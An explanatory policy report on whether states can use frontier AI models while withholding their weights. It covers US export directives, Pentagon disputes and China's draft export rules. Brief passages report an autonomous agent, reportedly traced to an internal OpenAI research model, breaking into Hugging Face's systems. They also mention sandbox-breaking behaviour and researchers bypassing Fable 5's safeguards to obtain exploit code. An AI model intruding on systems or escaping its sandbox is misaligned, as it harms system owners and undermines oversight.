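# Could a state use a frontier AI model while withholding its weights, and what would that mean for international competition?

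## What does it mean to withhold a model's weights?

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability yet reached. Most belong to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the United States and, somewhat behind them, Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. Some companies publish a model's weights, the learned numbers it runs on, so that anyone with suitable computers can run a copy. Others keep the weights and sell only the model's output. Withholding a model means using it while refusing to give others its weights, and sometimes refusing them any use of it.

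Companies already withhold the weights of the top models for commercial reasons. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that on 1 September 2026, the four best models on a composite index of test scores had closed weights and the next four had open weights. It is less clear whether a government could deliberately keep a model for its own agencies or firms while rival states go without, or how those rivals would respond.

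### Weights, training and running a model

Today's leading models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units that pass numbers to one another. Each connection between two units has a strength, called a weight. The weights are set during training, when the model makes guesses and an algorithm measures each error and adjusts the weights to make the next guess slightly better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) estimates that the first and most computationally intensive stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

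A large model's weights take up surprisingly little storage. Moonshot AI's flagship, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion weights. They fill about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each, or about 1.4 terabytes at half a byte each, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. Either version would fit on one large hard drive.

Unlike training, running a trained model (which engineers call inference) does not change its weights. The computer turns a user's text into numbers and combines them with the weights layer by layer to produce new text. Every request uses the same weights, which stay in the server's memory while the user's device sends and receives text. If demand grows, the owner loads the same weights onto more servers. This arrangement, called hosted access, lets a company serve millions of customers without giving them any part of its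 model.

Hosting also lets the owner control each exchange. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), when a user asks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 for help writing an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), a filter blocks the request and an older, weaker Claude model answers instead. The owner can also tighten the filter overnight, close an account or retire the model.

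Withheld weights may not stay only on the owner's machines. Anthropic also offers Fable 5.2 through Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure, according to BusinessToday's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. A hosted model may therefore run under contract in somebody else's data centres, and anyone who wants to keep the weights secret has to trust the operators of those data centres too.

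### The ladder of withholding

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes six levels of access to a model, from fully closed to fully open. Bengio and colleagues use a seven-step version that separates, for instance, the right to query a model from the right to retrain it for one's own purposes. Both scales sort releases mainly by what users can do with the model. Who the users are matters more for rivalry between states, and a scale based on that has five steps.

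Models with open weights are at the open end of the range. Moonshot AI opened hosted access to Kimi K3.1 Pro through its Kimi site in late October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirms that they were on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, by the following day. Outside China, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French company published the weights of Large 4 in late October. Models with open weights usually don't qualify as open source, though. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases, and none came with the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires.

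The next arrangement is hosted access for all, where anyone may use the model but no outsider gets the weights. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, is an example.

A narrower step is hosted access for approved users only. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos share one underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is available to everyone, while Mythos is available to organisations that apply through a verification programme for one of those two fields. Anthropic had tried a cruder version of this earlier in the year. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026), it gave about 150 organisations a preview of Mythos from April, before releasing the first Fable model to the public in June. Public access and approved access can therefore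 differ only in their safeguards and an application process, and the owner can move a customer from one to the other without sending anyone a new file.

On the step below that, only the owner and its government use the model. A company that built a version for classified networks and sold it to no one else would be on this step. Outsiders can mostly see only the rules for such arrangements, since neither party has much reason to advertise a particular system. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) notes that a June 2026 US memorandum on AI in national security lets agencies adapt commercial or open-source systems when their mission or security needs make ordinary commercial access unsuitable. That permission makes this step possible, but it isn't evidence that any agency has a frontier model to itself.

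The most closed case is an undisclosed model, which an organisation has finished and uses internally without outsiders knowing about it. Claude Mythos came close to this for a while. On 26 March 2026, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* that Anthropic had left a draft announcement of the model in a publicly searchable data store, among nearly 3,000 unpublished files. According to the draft, the company had already finished training the model and considered it by far the most powerful it had built. The model was not completely secret, because a small group of early customers was already testing it, but the public learned of it through a configuration error.

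In all of these cases except the government one, a company is doing the withholding, and for its own reasons.

### Three different secrets

The owner of an AI model can keep three things secret: its weights, its level of capability, and the fact that it exists. One of these can become known while another stays secret.

| Model and date | Weights | Level of capability | Existence |
|---|---|---|---|
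| Kimi K3.1 Pro, after 5 November 2026 | Public | Public; anyone can test it | Public |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Secret | Mostly public | Public |
| OpenAI's mathematics model, July 2025 | Secret | One result public | Public |
| Claude Mythos, before 26 March 2026 | Secret | Known to a few testers | Known to a few testers |

Outsiders can know that a model exists, and something of what it can do, without having access to it or its weights. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental, unreleased system had reached gold-medal level on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Outsiders learned of this ability but could not test the system on anything else. The Mythos leak similarly revealed the model's existence and its maker's opinion of it, including a warning about its skill at cyberattacks, but not its weights.

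Secrecy about a model's capability is the hardest of the three to describe, because it comes in degrees. An owner who sells hosted access to everyone reveals most of what the model can do, because outsiders can run their own tests. Filters hide some of it, so a rival that tests Fable 5.2 sees less of the underlying model's hacking skill than an approved Mythos user does. However, Anthropic has published a measure of that skill. Help Net Security reports the company's result that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities. A state might publish such results to impress its rivals, but probably not if it planned to exploit the vulnerabilities.

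A model's own actions can also reveal that it exists. Commey recounts that an autonomous agent broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, and that OpenAI's investigation in August traced the intrusion mainly to IM1, a research model the company used only internally.

### What a state can control

Governments enter this picture in three quite different ways, and much confusion comes from treating them as one.

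A state may own the model, which lets it choose how much of it to release, if any. In the nearest public example, a Swiss public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and chose the most open option, releasing all of it, including the weights, data and training code, as Mozilla notes.

A state may instead use a company's model, through a licence or legal compulsion. It may have a copy of the weights on government machines, or it may be a customer of a hosted service, in which case the company can change the model or switch it off. The June 2026 memorandum addresses this weakness by requiring agencies to prevent vendors, as well as adversaries, from unilaterally disabling or materially altering mission systems. Commandeering a model would remove the company's power to refuse, but it would not give the state the company's engineers, and without them the seized model would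 probably fall behind the company's next one.

In the remaining case, a state doesn't use the model itself and only decides who abroad may have it. In 2024 the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration listed the available tools in *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* ("dual-use" meaning useful for both civilian and harmful or military ends), including bans on publishing weights, export controls, licences for firms that receive weights, and limits on hosted access. Since then, the United States has temporarily restricted the distribution of OpenAI and Anthropic models, in June 2026, and China has drafted its own export rules.

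A state that doesn't own its frontier models needs both a licence and an export rule to use a model while withholding its weights. A licence lets an agency use the model, but the company may also be selling it to the agency's rivals. An export rule keeps the model from foreigners but doesn't give the government use of it. If the state combines the two, the company could lose customers abroad.

### Why weights are not enough, and why publishing them is final

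A copy of the weights is useless without compute, the processing power to run it. Amazon's open-weight model Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters and needs at least four data-centre chips in its most compressed form and sixteen in its full form, according to Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo*. Moonshot recommends at least 64 such chips for Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, and Commey concludes that for anyone without that kind of installation, being able to download a model is still far from being able to use it. Smaller models are much easier to run. The larger of the two that OpenAI published in 2025 runs on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory.

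Those are the requirements for running a model at all, and using it heavily takes far more. In an Anthropic demonstration described by BusinessToday, Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 AI agents over eight days to build a prototype operating system. An intelligence service that wanted to search a whole country's software for flaws would need at least that much capacity every day. So a rival that steals the weights but has few chips gains only part of what the owner has. A state that withholds a model also gains little if it can't run the model widely.

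Bengio and colleagues point out that no one can call back all the copies of a model's weights once people have downloaded them. Hugging Face can delete its own copy, which will stop casual users, but a determined user will find the file elsewhere or already have it. A developer that hosts a model can fix it for everyone, but people who have downloaded the weights don't have to install an update. The download also leaves out any protections that run on the developer's servers, as Mistral warned users of Large 4, according to the Russian news report *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026). A skilled user can train away the protections built into the weights themselves.

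An owner who withholds a model's weights can publish them later, but publishing can't be undone. OpenAI released the largest version of GPT-2, an early language model, 264 days after announcing it, and Moonshot offered Kimi K3 only as a hosted service for eleven days before publishing its weights. Governments can't recall published weights either. As Commey observes, China's rules for domestic AI services give Beijing no power over copies of Chinese models abroad, and American chip controls can't stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing a model it has already trained. A state that starts withholding can therefore do so only with models whose weights aren't yet public.

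The first question is whether, and for how long, a state can keep using a frontier model while its rivals get neither the weights nor another model of roughly the same capability. If it can, the second question is how that would affect rivals who know or suspect that they are behind, and countries that had relied on someone else's model.

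## How does the United States control models that it also uses?

The US government has no publicly known frontier model of its own. Its agencies use companies' models, and in 2026 the government also began deciding who else could use them. Different departments handled the government's own use and other users' access under different laws, and they interfered with each other's work.

### Company models on classified machines

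Early in 2025 OpenAI agreed to deploy one of its "o-series" models, which reason at length before answering, on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. The laboratory then moved Venado to a classified network. On 28 August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado was running OpenAI's o3 for national security research, on subjects such as the ageing of plutonium. Two other weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, share Venado.

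The laboratory's announcement did not use the word "weights", but o3 runs on Venado's own chips, so OpenAI must have allowed a copy of the weights onto a government machine. With that copy, the laboratories could use the model without sending secrets to OpenAI's servers. They did not gain an ability that others lacked, because OpenAI was also selling access to o3 to the public. The model wasn't quite at the frontier either, since OpenAI had released a newer one, GPT-5, three weeks earlier.

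The military has since made similar arrangements with more companies. The Pentagon reached agreements in May with eight AI companies to deploy their technology on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security. The memorandum also directs agencies to build high-security computing centres that can run future AI systems at scale. The fact sheet omits the names of the companies and models, so outsiders can't tell from it whether any agency runs a version that the public can't buy.

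### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A company that supplies a model can set conditions on its use. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025 that ruled out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. According to Security Boulevard's *NSA Confirms Use of Anthropic's Mythos Despite Pentagon Blacklist* (2026), the arrangement broke down in January 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use".

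In February the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", a label it normally reserves for firms tied to foreign adversaries, and told military contractors to stop doing business with the company. The Pentagon had other suppliers. OpenAI signed a contract for AI services on classified systems the day after the government moved against Anthropic, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), an article from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank.

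The courts have split over the designation. In March, Anthropic won a court order against a ban on government use of its technology, according to *US government works to give agencies use of Anthropic's powerful Mythos*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. In August, a federal court in California found that one version of the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. But on 25 September, a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold the Pentagon's designation under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The Next Web reported in October that Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case, and as of mid-November the ruling stood.

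That argument applies to other companies too. Whoever trains a model shapes how it behaves, and a government that receives a copy of the weights receives that behaviour too. The Pentagon could stop buying from Anthropic and press its contractors to do the same, but that did not get it the model on the terms it wanted. The June memorandum deals with part of the problem through its rule against vendors disabling or altering military systems and its instruction to bring in models from several vendors. A company can still turn down a contract with those terms.

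### Who could use Mythos

In April 2026 the dispute became awkward for the government, because Anthropic now had a model that US security agencies wanted. The company announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and gave it to about 50 organisations, mostly to find flaws in their own software. Anthropic itself was withholding the model from everyone else at this point, because it feared that hackers would use it to break into other people's systems. It had briefed senior officials on the model's offensive and defensive abilities before the release.

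On the day of the announcement, the Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve met Wall Street leaders and urged them to use Mythos on their own systems, according to Bloomberg. A week later the government's chief information officer, Gregory Barbaccia, told Cabinet departments that his office was preparing safeguards that might let them use a modified version. On 19 April, Axios reported in *Scoop* (2026) that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, was already using the model. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, whose leaders were arguing in court that Anthropic's tools endangered national security. Civilian agencies moved more slowly. On 10 June their technology chiefs still had no clear White House direction on how to get and use Mythos, according to *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (Kelley and DiMolfetta,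 2026).

Anthropic then proposed to give about 70 more organisations access, for a total of about 120, and the White House objected. *White House Opposes Anthropic's Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by the Hindustan Times, gives two reasons, both from unnamed people familiar with the matter. Officials were concerned about security, and some also worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve that many more users without hampering the government's own use.

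The worry about computing power comes from one person's account, but it makes sense. Customers of a hosted model share the same pool of chips, and a model that searches large bodies of code for flaws uses a lot of them. So a government that depends on the company's servers has a reason to keep out other customers, even friendly and harmless ones. It wouldn't have that reason if it ran its own copy on its own chips, as Los Alamos does.

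The objection delayed the expansion by a few weeks at most, and there is no sign that the White House used any legal power to enforce it. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries would get the preview, after several weeks of work with the US government and others. These were in addition to the first 50, so TechSpot's figure of about 150 since April is too low.

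### Executive Order 14409

On the same day, 2 June, President Trump signed an order that turned this kind of informal bargaining into a procedure, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave several agencies 60 days to build a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, sets the score above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".

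The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for the companies that develop such models. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model in development is likely to be covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and the two sides can choose those partners together. An earlier draft of the order asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The order states that it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

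The 30 days come before the release to selected partners, and the public may wait longer. During those 30 days, the government could be the only user of the model outside the company that made it. This is the closest American policy comes to a planned period of exclusive use, though it is short and a developer can decline it. The order does not specify whether "access" means a copy of the weights or an account on the company's servers. It does require limits on use and protection of the developer's intellectual property, which suggests that the company would keep ownership either way.

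The government had early access to some models for testing before the order. Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026) reports that in May, Google, Microsoft and xAI joined OpenAI and Anthropic in letting the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examine their models before release. The order gives a larger role to the NSA, which both tests models and uses them in its own work. The NSA therefore has some interest in seeing strong models early and in others having to wait.

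The agencies finished the framework by the early August deadline, and the government has kept it private. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) notes that the order classifies the test but not the framework. Even so, officials showed the framework only to participating companies, and the companies at the White House meeting agreed to it, according to Fortune (2026). Outsiders do not know which models it covers, who the trusted partners are or, as Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) points out, whether any foreign government is among them. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) asked whether it would prevent companies from sharing models with other governments.

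### The directive of 12 June

Ten days after signing an order that disclaimed any power to license models, the administration required a licence for two of them. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and the less restricted Mythos 5 to a small group of partners. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. The government learned of their report, and on 12 June Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

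Lutnick required the company to get a licence before exporting either model to "any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, 2026, reprinted from Bloomberg). He said that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Miami Herald, 2026, from Reuters).

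The letter's restriction applied inside the United States because of a rule on "deemed exports". Under US export law, showing controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil can count as sending it to that person's home country. The restriction therefore covered foreign customers in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, who could no longer work with their company's newest models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the directive took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

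Commerce then relaxed the controls in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick exempted Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. In his letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on both models.

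| From | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Public, worldwide | A small group of partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | Approved US organisations |
| 1 July | Public, worldwide | Approved US organisations, with talks on adding others |

Anthropic and the administration disagree about whether the original bypass was serious. Anthropic ran the same tasks on other models and found that several weaker ones, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 from China, could find the same flaws. All the models it tried could write the same exploit demonstration. If that is right, a Chinese company could already supply what was in the Amazon report, so the directive did not deny it to China. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, and administration officials said the company had failed to take Amazon's warning seriously. The government may also have cared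 less about these flaws than about what a better bypass could unlock. Anthropic itself describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

Lutnick issued the directive as an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a particular company needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that Commerce often sends such letters to firms that sell chips and chip-making equipment to China, but that none had been this broad. Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also relied on the department's export regulations, which let it require a licence when an item might reach the military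 intelligence services of certain countries.

The second provision does not fit a worldwide ban well because it concerns particular countries and uses. A larger difficulty is that Commerce had never treated the use of a hosted model as an export. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, cites three advisory opinions from 2009 to 2014 in which the department took the view that using cloud software was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, and that bill would be unnecessary if the department already had the power.

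Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* distinguishes receiving a model's weights from using the model. Weights are the technology itself, so giving them to a foreigner is probably an export, whereas a user of Fable receives only answers. Commerce could reply that a rival can learn from enough answers to train a similar model, a technique called distillation. The essay counters that programmers can sometimes, with much effort, reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the deemed-export rule excludes that version. On this reading, the law gives the government firmer control over weights than over use, although the administration had rescinded the rule that would have put model weights on the export control list.

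The procedure was also contentious. Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) published a letter asking whether Commerce had followed the notice process that the 2018 Act requires for emerging technologies. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the directive and were not required to, according to S&P Global (2026). An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, a week before Commerce lifted the controls.

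### From requests to approvals

The directive also affected companies that had not received it. On 26 June, as OpenAI was about to launch its GPT-5.6 models, the government asked it to start with a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI agreed, told the government who the partners were, and called the arrangement a short-term step. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July.

The Center for American Progress argues that these episodes amount to a licensing system in practice, since a company that refuses a request can expect the same treatment as Anthropic. That is a fair reading of the incentives, but OpenAI was legally free to refuse, and one delayed launch is weak evidence of how the government will treat later ones. The think tank wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with public disclosure and court review. Anthropic objected to the June directive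 on similar grounds. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

The government also gained promises of access from the June dispute. When the controls ended, Anthropic promised to give designated agencies earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It also promised technical staff to work with government testers and a "significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. The allocation would partly address the concern about computing power that officials had in the spring.

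### The September accord

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. The accord is a single page of voluntary commitments with four layers, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The first three are controls on models during training and use, an internal team to check those controls, and an independent outside reviewer. The fourth is oversight by the company's board, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

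None of these layers gives the government access to a model. The accord concerns how companies supervise themselves, so the August framework remains the only general arrangement for early government use. The latest step, a meeting between officials and the six signatories on 3 December, didn't change that. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they agreed on dates. The companies are to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027.

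Congress may take up the question next. Democrats won both houses in November. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the lawmakers who will lead committees in January have promised to investigate AI companies and the industry's ties to the White House. These lawmakers haven't settled on what legislation, if any, would follow.

### Use without ownership

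The United States is involved with AI models in two of the three ways a state can be. It uses models that companies own, and it restricts who else may have them. Events in 2026 suggest that doing both is harder than doing either alone. The strictest export rule the government had ever placed on an AI model was in force from 12 to 26 June, and it caused American customers to lose access to the model along with everyone else.

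In the four days after 26 June, the United States came closer to withholding a frontier model while American organisations used it. The Commerce Department controlled the list of who could use Mythos 5, which allowed approved American organisations and shut out foreigners who weren't on it. But Anthropic still held the weights and ran the servers, and the restriction relied on a disputed reading of export law.

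An agency with its own copy of the model on a classified machine could have kept working through June while the company's public service was off, and it would not have had to compete with other customers for chips. It would still depend on the company for the next model, and the US government has not publicly tried to take over model development.

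## Why is China moving to restrict weights that its companies used to publish?

The American government spent 2026 trying to control who could use models whose weights had never been public. Chinese companies, by contrast, have published the weights of most of their best models. On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement 48, a draft that would require the companies that own China's strongest models to get a licence before sending the weights abroad.

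### Why the companies published

Chinese companies published their weights mostly because they were behind their American competitors. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, describes them as fast followers that won trust by showing their weights and architectures. They gave up revenue in exchange for worldwide adoption. A foreign business has little reason to pay for a closed Chinese model that is weaker than a closed American one, but more reason to use a free model that it can adapt and run on its own machines without sending data to China. In July, The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* put the Chinese lag at about seven months and attributed the popularity of Alibaba's Qwen models abroad to their openness.

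A shortage of chips also gave Chinese companies a reason to publish their weights. A company that hosts a popular model needs enough processing power for all its users, and American export controls have made the best chips hard for Chinese firms to get. When a company publishes its weights, whoever downloads them supplies the processing power to run the model.

Competition at home also made it hard for one company to stop publishing weights on its own. Shortly before April 2026, Alibaba kept its top model closed for the first time, according to Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*, by Graham Webster of Stanford. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai continued to publish theirs, so customers who wanted weights could use those instead.

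The Chinese government encouraged companies to publish their weights. Xi Jinping called for open source and sharing when he opened the 2026 World AI Conference. Webster points out that officials already had the power to limit open releases but hadn't used it, which suggested that they didn't think the security risk was serious enough to justify limits.

### What changed in the summer

That seemed to shift in July. According to The Standard's *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report, the Commerce Ministry had spent about a month meeting Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to their most advanced models. The talks covered closed and open models, including some unreleased ones. The report relies on three unnamed people, one of whom said officials had also discussed making any leak or theft of AI technology an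 offence under the national security law. Two said the limits might apply only to future models, which makes sense, since nobody can recall weights that are already public.

Two of the sources said that Chinese authorities were deeply worried about Anthropic's Mythos and feared that Washington might use it against Chinese interests. The link between that fear and restricting Chinese weights is probably the wish for a Chinese equivalent. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese security firm 360, had said publicly that China needs its own Mythos. If a Chinese company built such a model and published the weights, American agencies could run it too, as could any criminal with enough chips. Publishing weights carried little risk for the Chinese state while Chinese models were well behind, but the risk grows as they catch up, as Kimi K3 did over the summer.

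Beijing had already acted to keep AI companies, as well as models, from leaving China. In April the state planner ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders that had moved to Singapore.

### What Announcement 48 covers

China has a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. Beijing added algorithms to it in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its owner sold the app's American assets, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

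Announcement 48 would add 40 technologies, 23 in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, counts six of the AI entries as prohibited and 17 as restricted. A company can apply for a licence to export a restricted technology, but not a prohibited one.

The prohibited entries mostly concern security. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists AI tools that write malicious code and keep altering it to evade detection, if those tools can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. It also lists high-performance AI agents for use in those areas, and large models that a company offers as a service after training them on "core data", the most sensitive class of data in Chinese law. The entry on agents comes closest to a state keeping a system for itself, because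 a Chinese company that built an agent for the military could not export the technology at all. But the entry only restricts exports and is not evidence that such agents exist.

The restricted class is broader and includes AI-assisted searches for software flaws, some chip designs, and translation software for China's minority languages. Two of its entries matter most for frontier models.

The first entry covers large models that a company offers as a service after training them on "important data". China's internet regulator defines this as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. The entry does not apply if such data make up no more than 0.1% of a model's training data and the company meets some other conditions, or if the data were lawfully public.

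The second entry covers the "core technology" of any model that passes one of three thresholds. Core technology means the weights, key checkpoints (copies saved partway through training), source code, architecture, and methods for training and running the model faster. Jincheng Tongda & Neal note that the 0.1% exemption doesn't apply to this entry. A model that contains no sensitive data could therefore still need a licence.

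### Three thresholds, applied to real models

A model passes if it took at least 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP, individual calculations by a chip) to train, has at least two trillion parameters (roughly its number of weights), or ranks in the world's top ten at the time of export.

The same compute figure appears in American rules, including a 2023 executive order by President Biden. As of 20 October, no released Chinese model was estimated to be near it. ChinaTalk, using figures from the research group Epoch AI, put the largest Chinese training runs at roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of the threshold. Four Chinese models did have more than two trillion parameters: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B.

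These models can be so large and need so little training compute because of a design called mixture of experts, which activates only a small part of the network for each piece of text. China Telecom's Xing4.1-Preview, for example, has 285 billion parameters and activates 17 billion at a time, according to unwire.hk's *中國電信用華為晶片預訓練 Xing4.1-Preview 動用 8,192 顆* (2026). Training compute depends mainly on the active part. A common rule of thumb is

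C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of operations, N the number of active parameters and D the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. By Alibaba's naming convention, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B has 2.4 trillion parameters, 95 billion of them active. On this rule it would reach 10^26 FLOP only after about 175 trillion tokens. If all 2.4 trillion parameters were active, it would get there after about 7 trillion.

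So a compute threshold alone would miss China's largest models, which the parameter threshold covers. A developer could avoid the parameter threshold by keeping a model just under two trillion parameters, but Chinese models are getting larger. DeepSeek, Xiaomi, Meituan and Z.ai all have models near or above one trillion, and ChinaTalk expects their next releases to exceed two trillion. In September, Alibaba announced plans for models of 5 to 10 trillion. The same threshold would probably cover more of the leading models with each generation.

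The ranking test is the loosest of the three and leaves officials a lot of discretion. It counts public rankings by "mainstream" Chinese and foreign testing bodies and large industrial platforms, which can measure overall performance, specialised abilities, worldwide usage, safety, training efficiency "or others". The draft names no ranking body, and rankings often disagree. As ChinaTalk points out, a top-ten place on one narrow measure might be enough, and the usage measure could bring in a weaker but popular model.

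### Exporting weights and selling answers

The Commerce Ministry's test for large models is whether restricted technology moves abroad from China. In *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, 谢 and 黄 (2026) reported for the state news agency Xinhua that the ministry's spokesman applied this test to the main ways a company can sell a model to foreigners.

| How a restricted model reaches foreigners | What they receive | Treatment under the draft |
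|---|---|---|
| Hosted service through an app, a website or a programming interface | Answers | Outside the large-model controls |
| Lightweight version on the user's own device | A reduced model | Outside the large-model controls |
| Chinese company's own cloud servers abroad | Answers, though the weights leave China | Licence, which may be automatic |
| Copy of the weights for a foreign customer to run | The full model | Licence |
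| Open release | The full model, for everyone | Automatic licence, then no control |

The Chinese ministry treats only the transfer of the technology as an export. Critics of the June directive in the United States wanted the Commerce Department to make a similar distinction. The ministry's approach lets companies keep earning money abroad without handing over the full weights, but foreign rivals can still test the models and train on their answers.

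The ministry's assurance about hosted services covers only models in the restricted class. The prohibited class has a separate entry for models trained on core data, and that entry applies specifically to models that companies offer as a service.

Hosting also takes chips, and a new US rule makes these harder for Chinese companies to rent. According to AnJie Broad's *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026), the rule took effect on 19 November for data centres outside the United States that use advanced chips. Suppliers may need a licence to send such chips to a centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China. Centres that already provide that much must get a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue. So the Chinese draft favours hosted services over the export of weights, while the US rule makes those services harder for Chinese companies to run on foreign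 chips. For a company short of computing power, open release would still be the cheapest way to reach foreign users.

### What happens to open releases

Two provisions soften the draft considerably. The controls don't cover technology that is already public through open release or academic papers, so nothing changes for Kimi K3's weights. A new model's weights aren't public until the company publishes them, and publishing sends them abroad, so the company would need a licence. The ministry says it will grant an automatic one practically as soon as the company files. Automatic licences would also cover data centres that Chinese companies build and run abroad, joint research that uses foreign resources, and a few other cases. After publication, the controls no longer apply to the weights because they count as public.

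The full text in 中金在线's *两部门拟修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》 增列部分人工智能、生物医药、光伏技术* (2026) also includes a promise of easier terms for exports among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed. Beijing could therefore end up favoring some countries over others.

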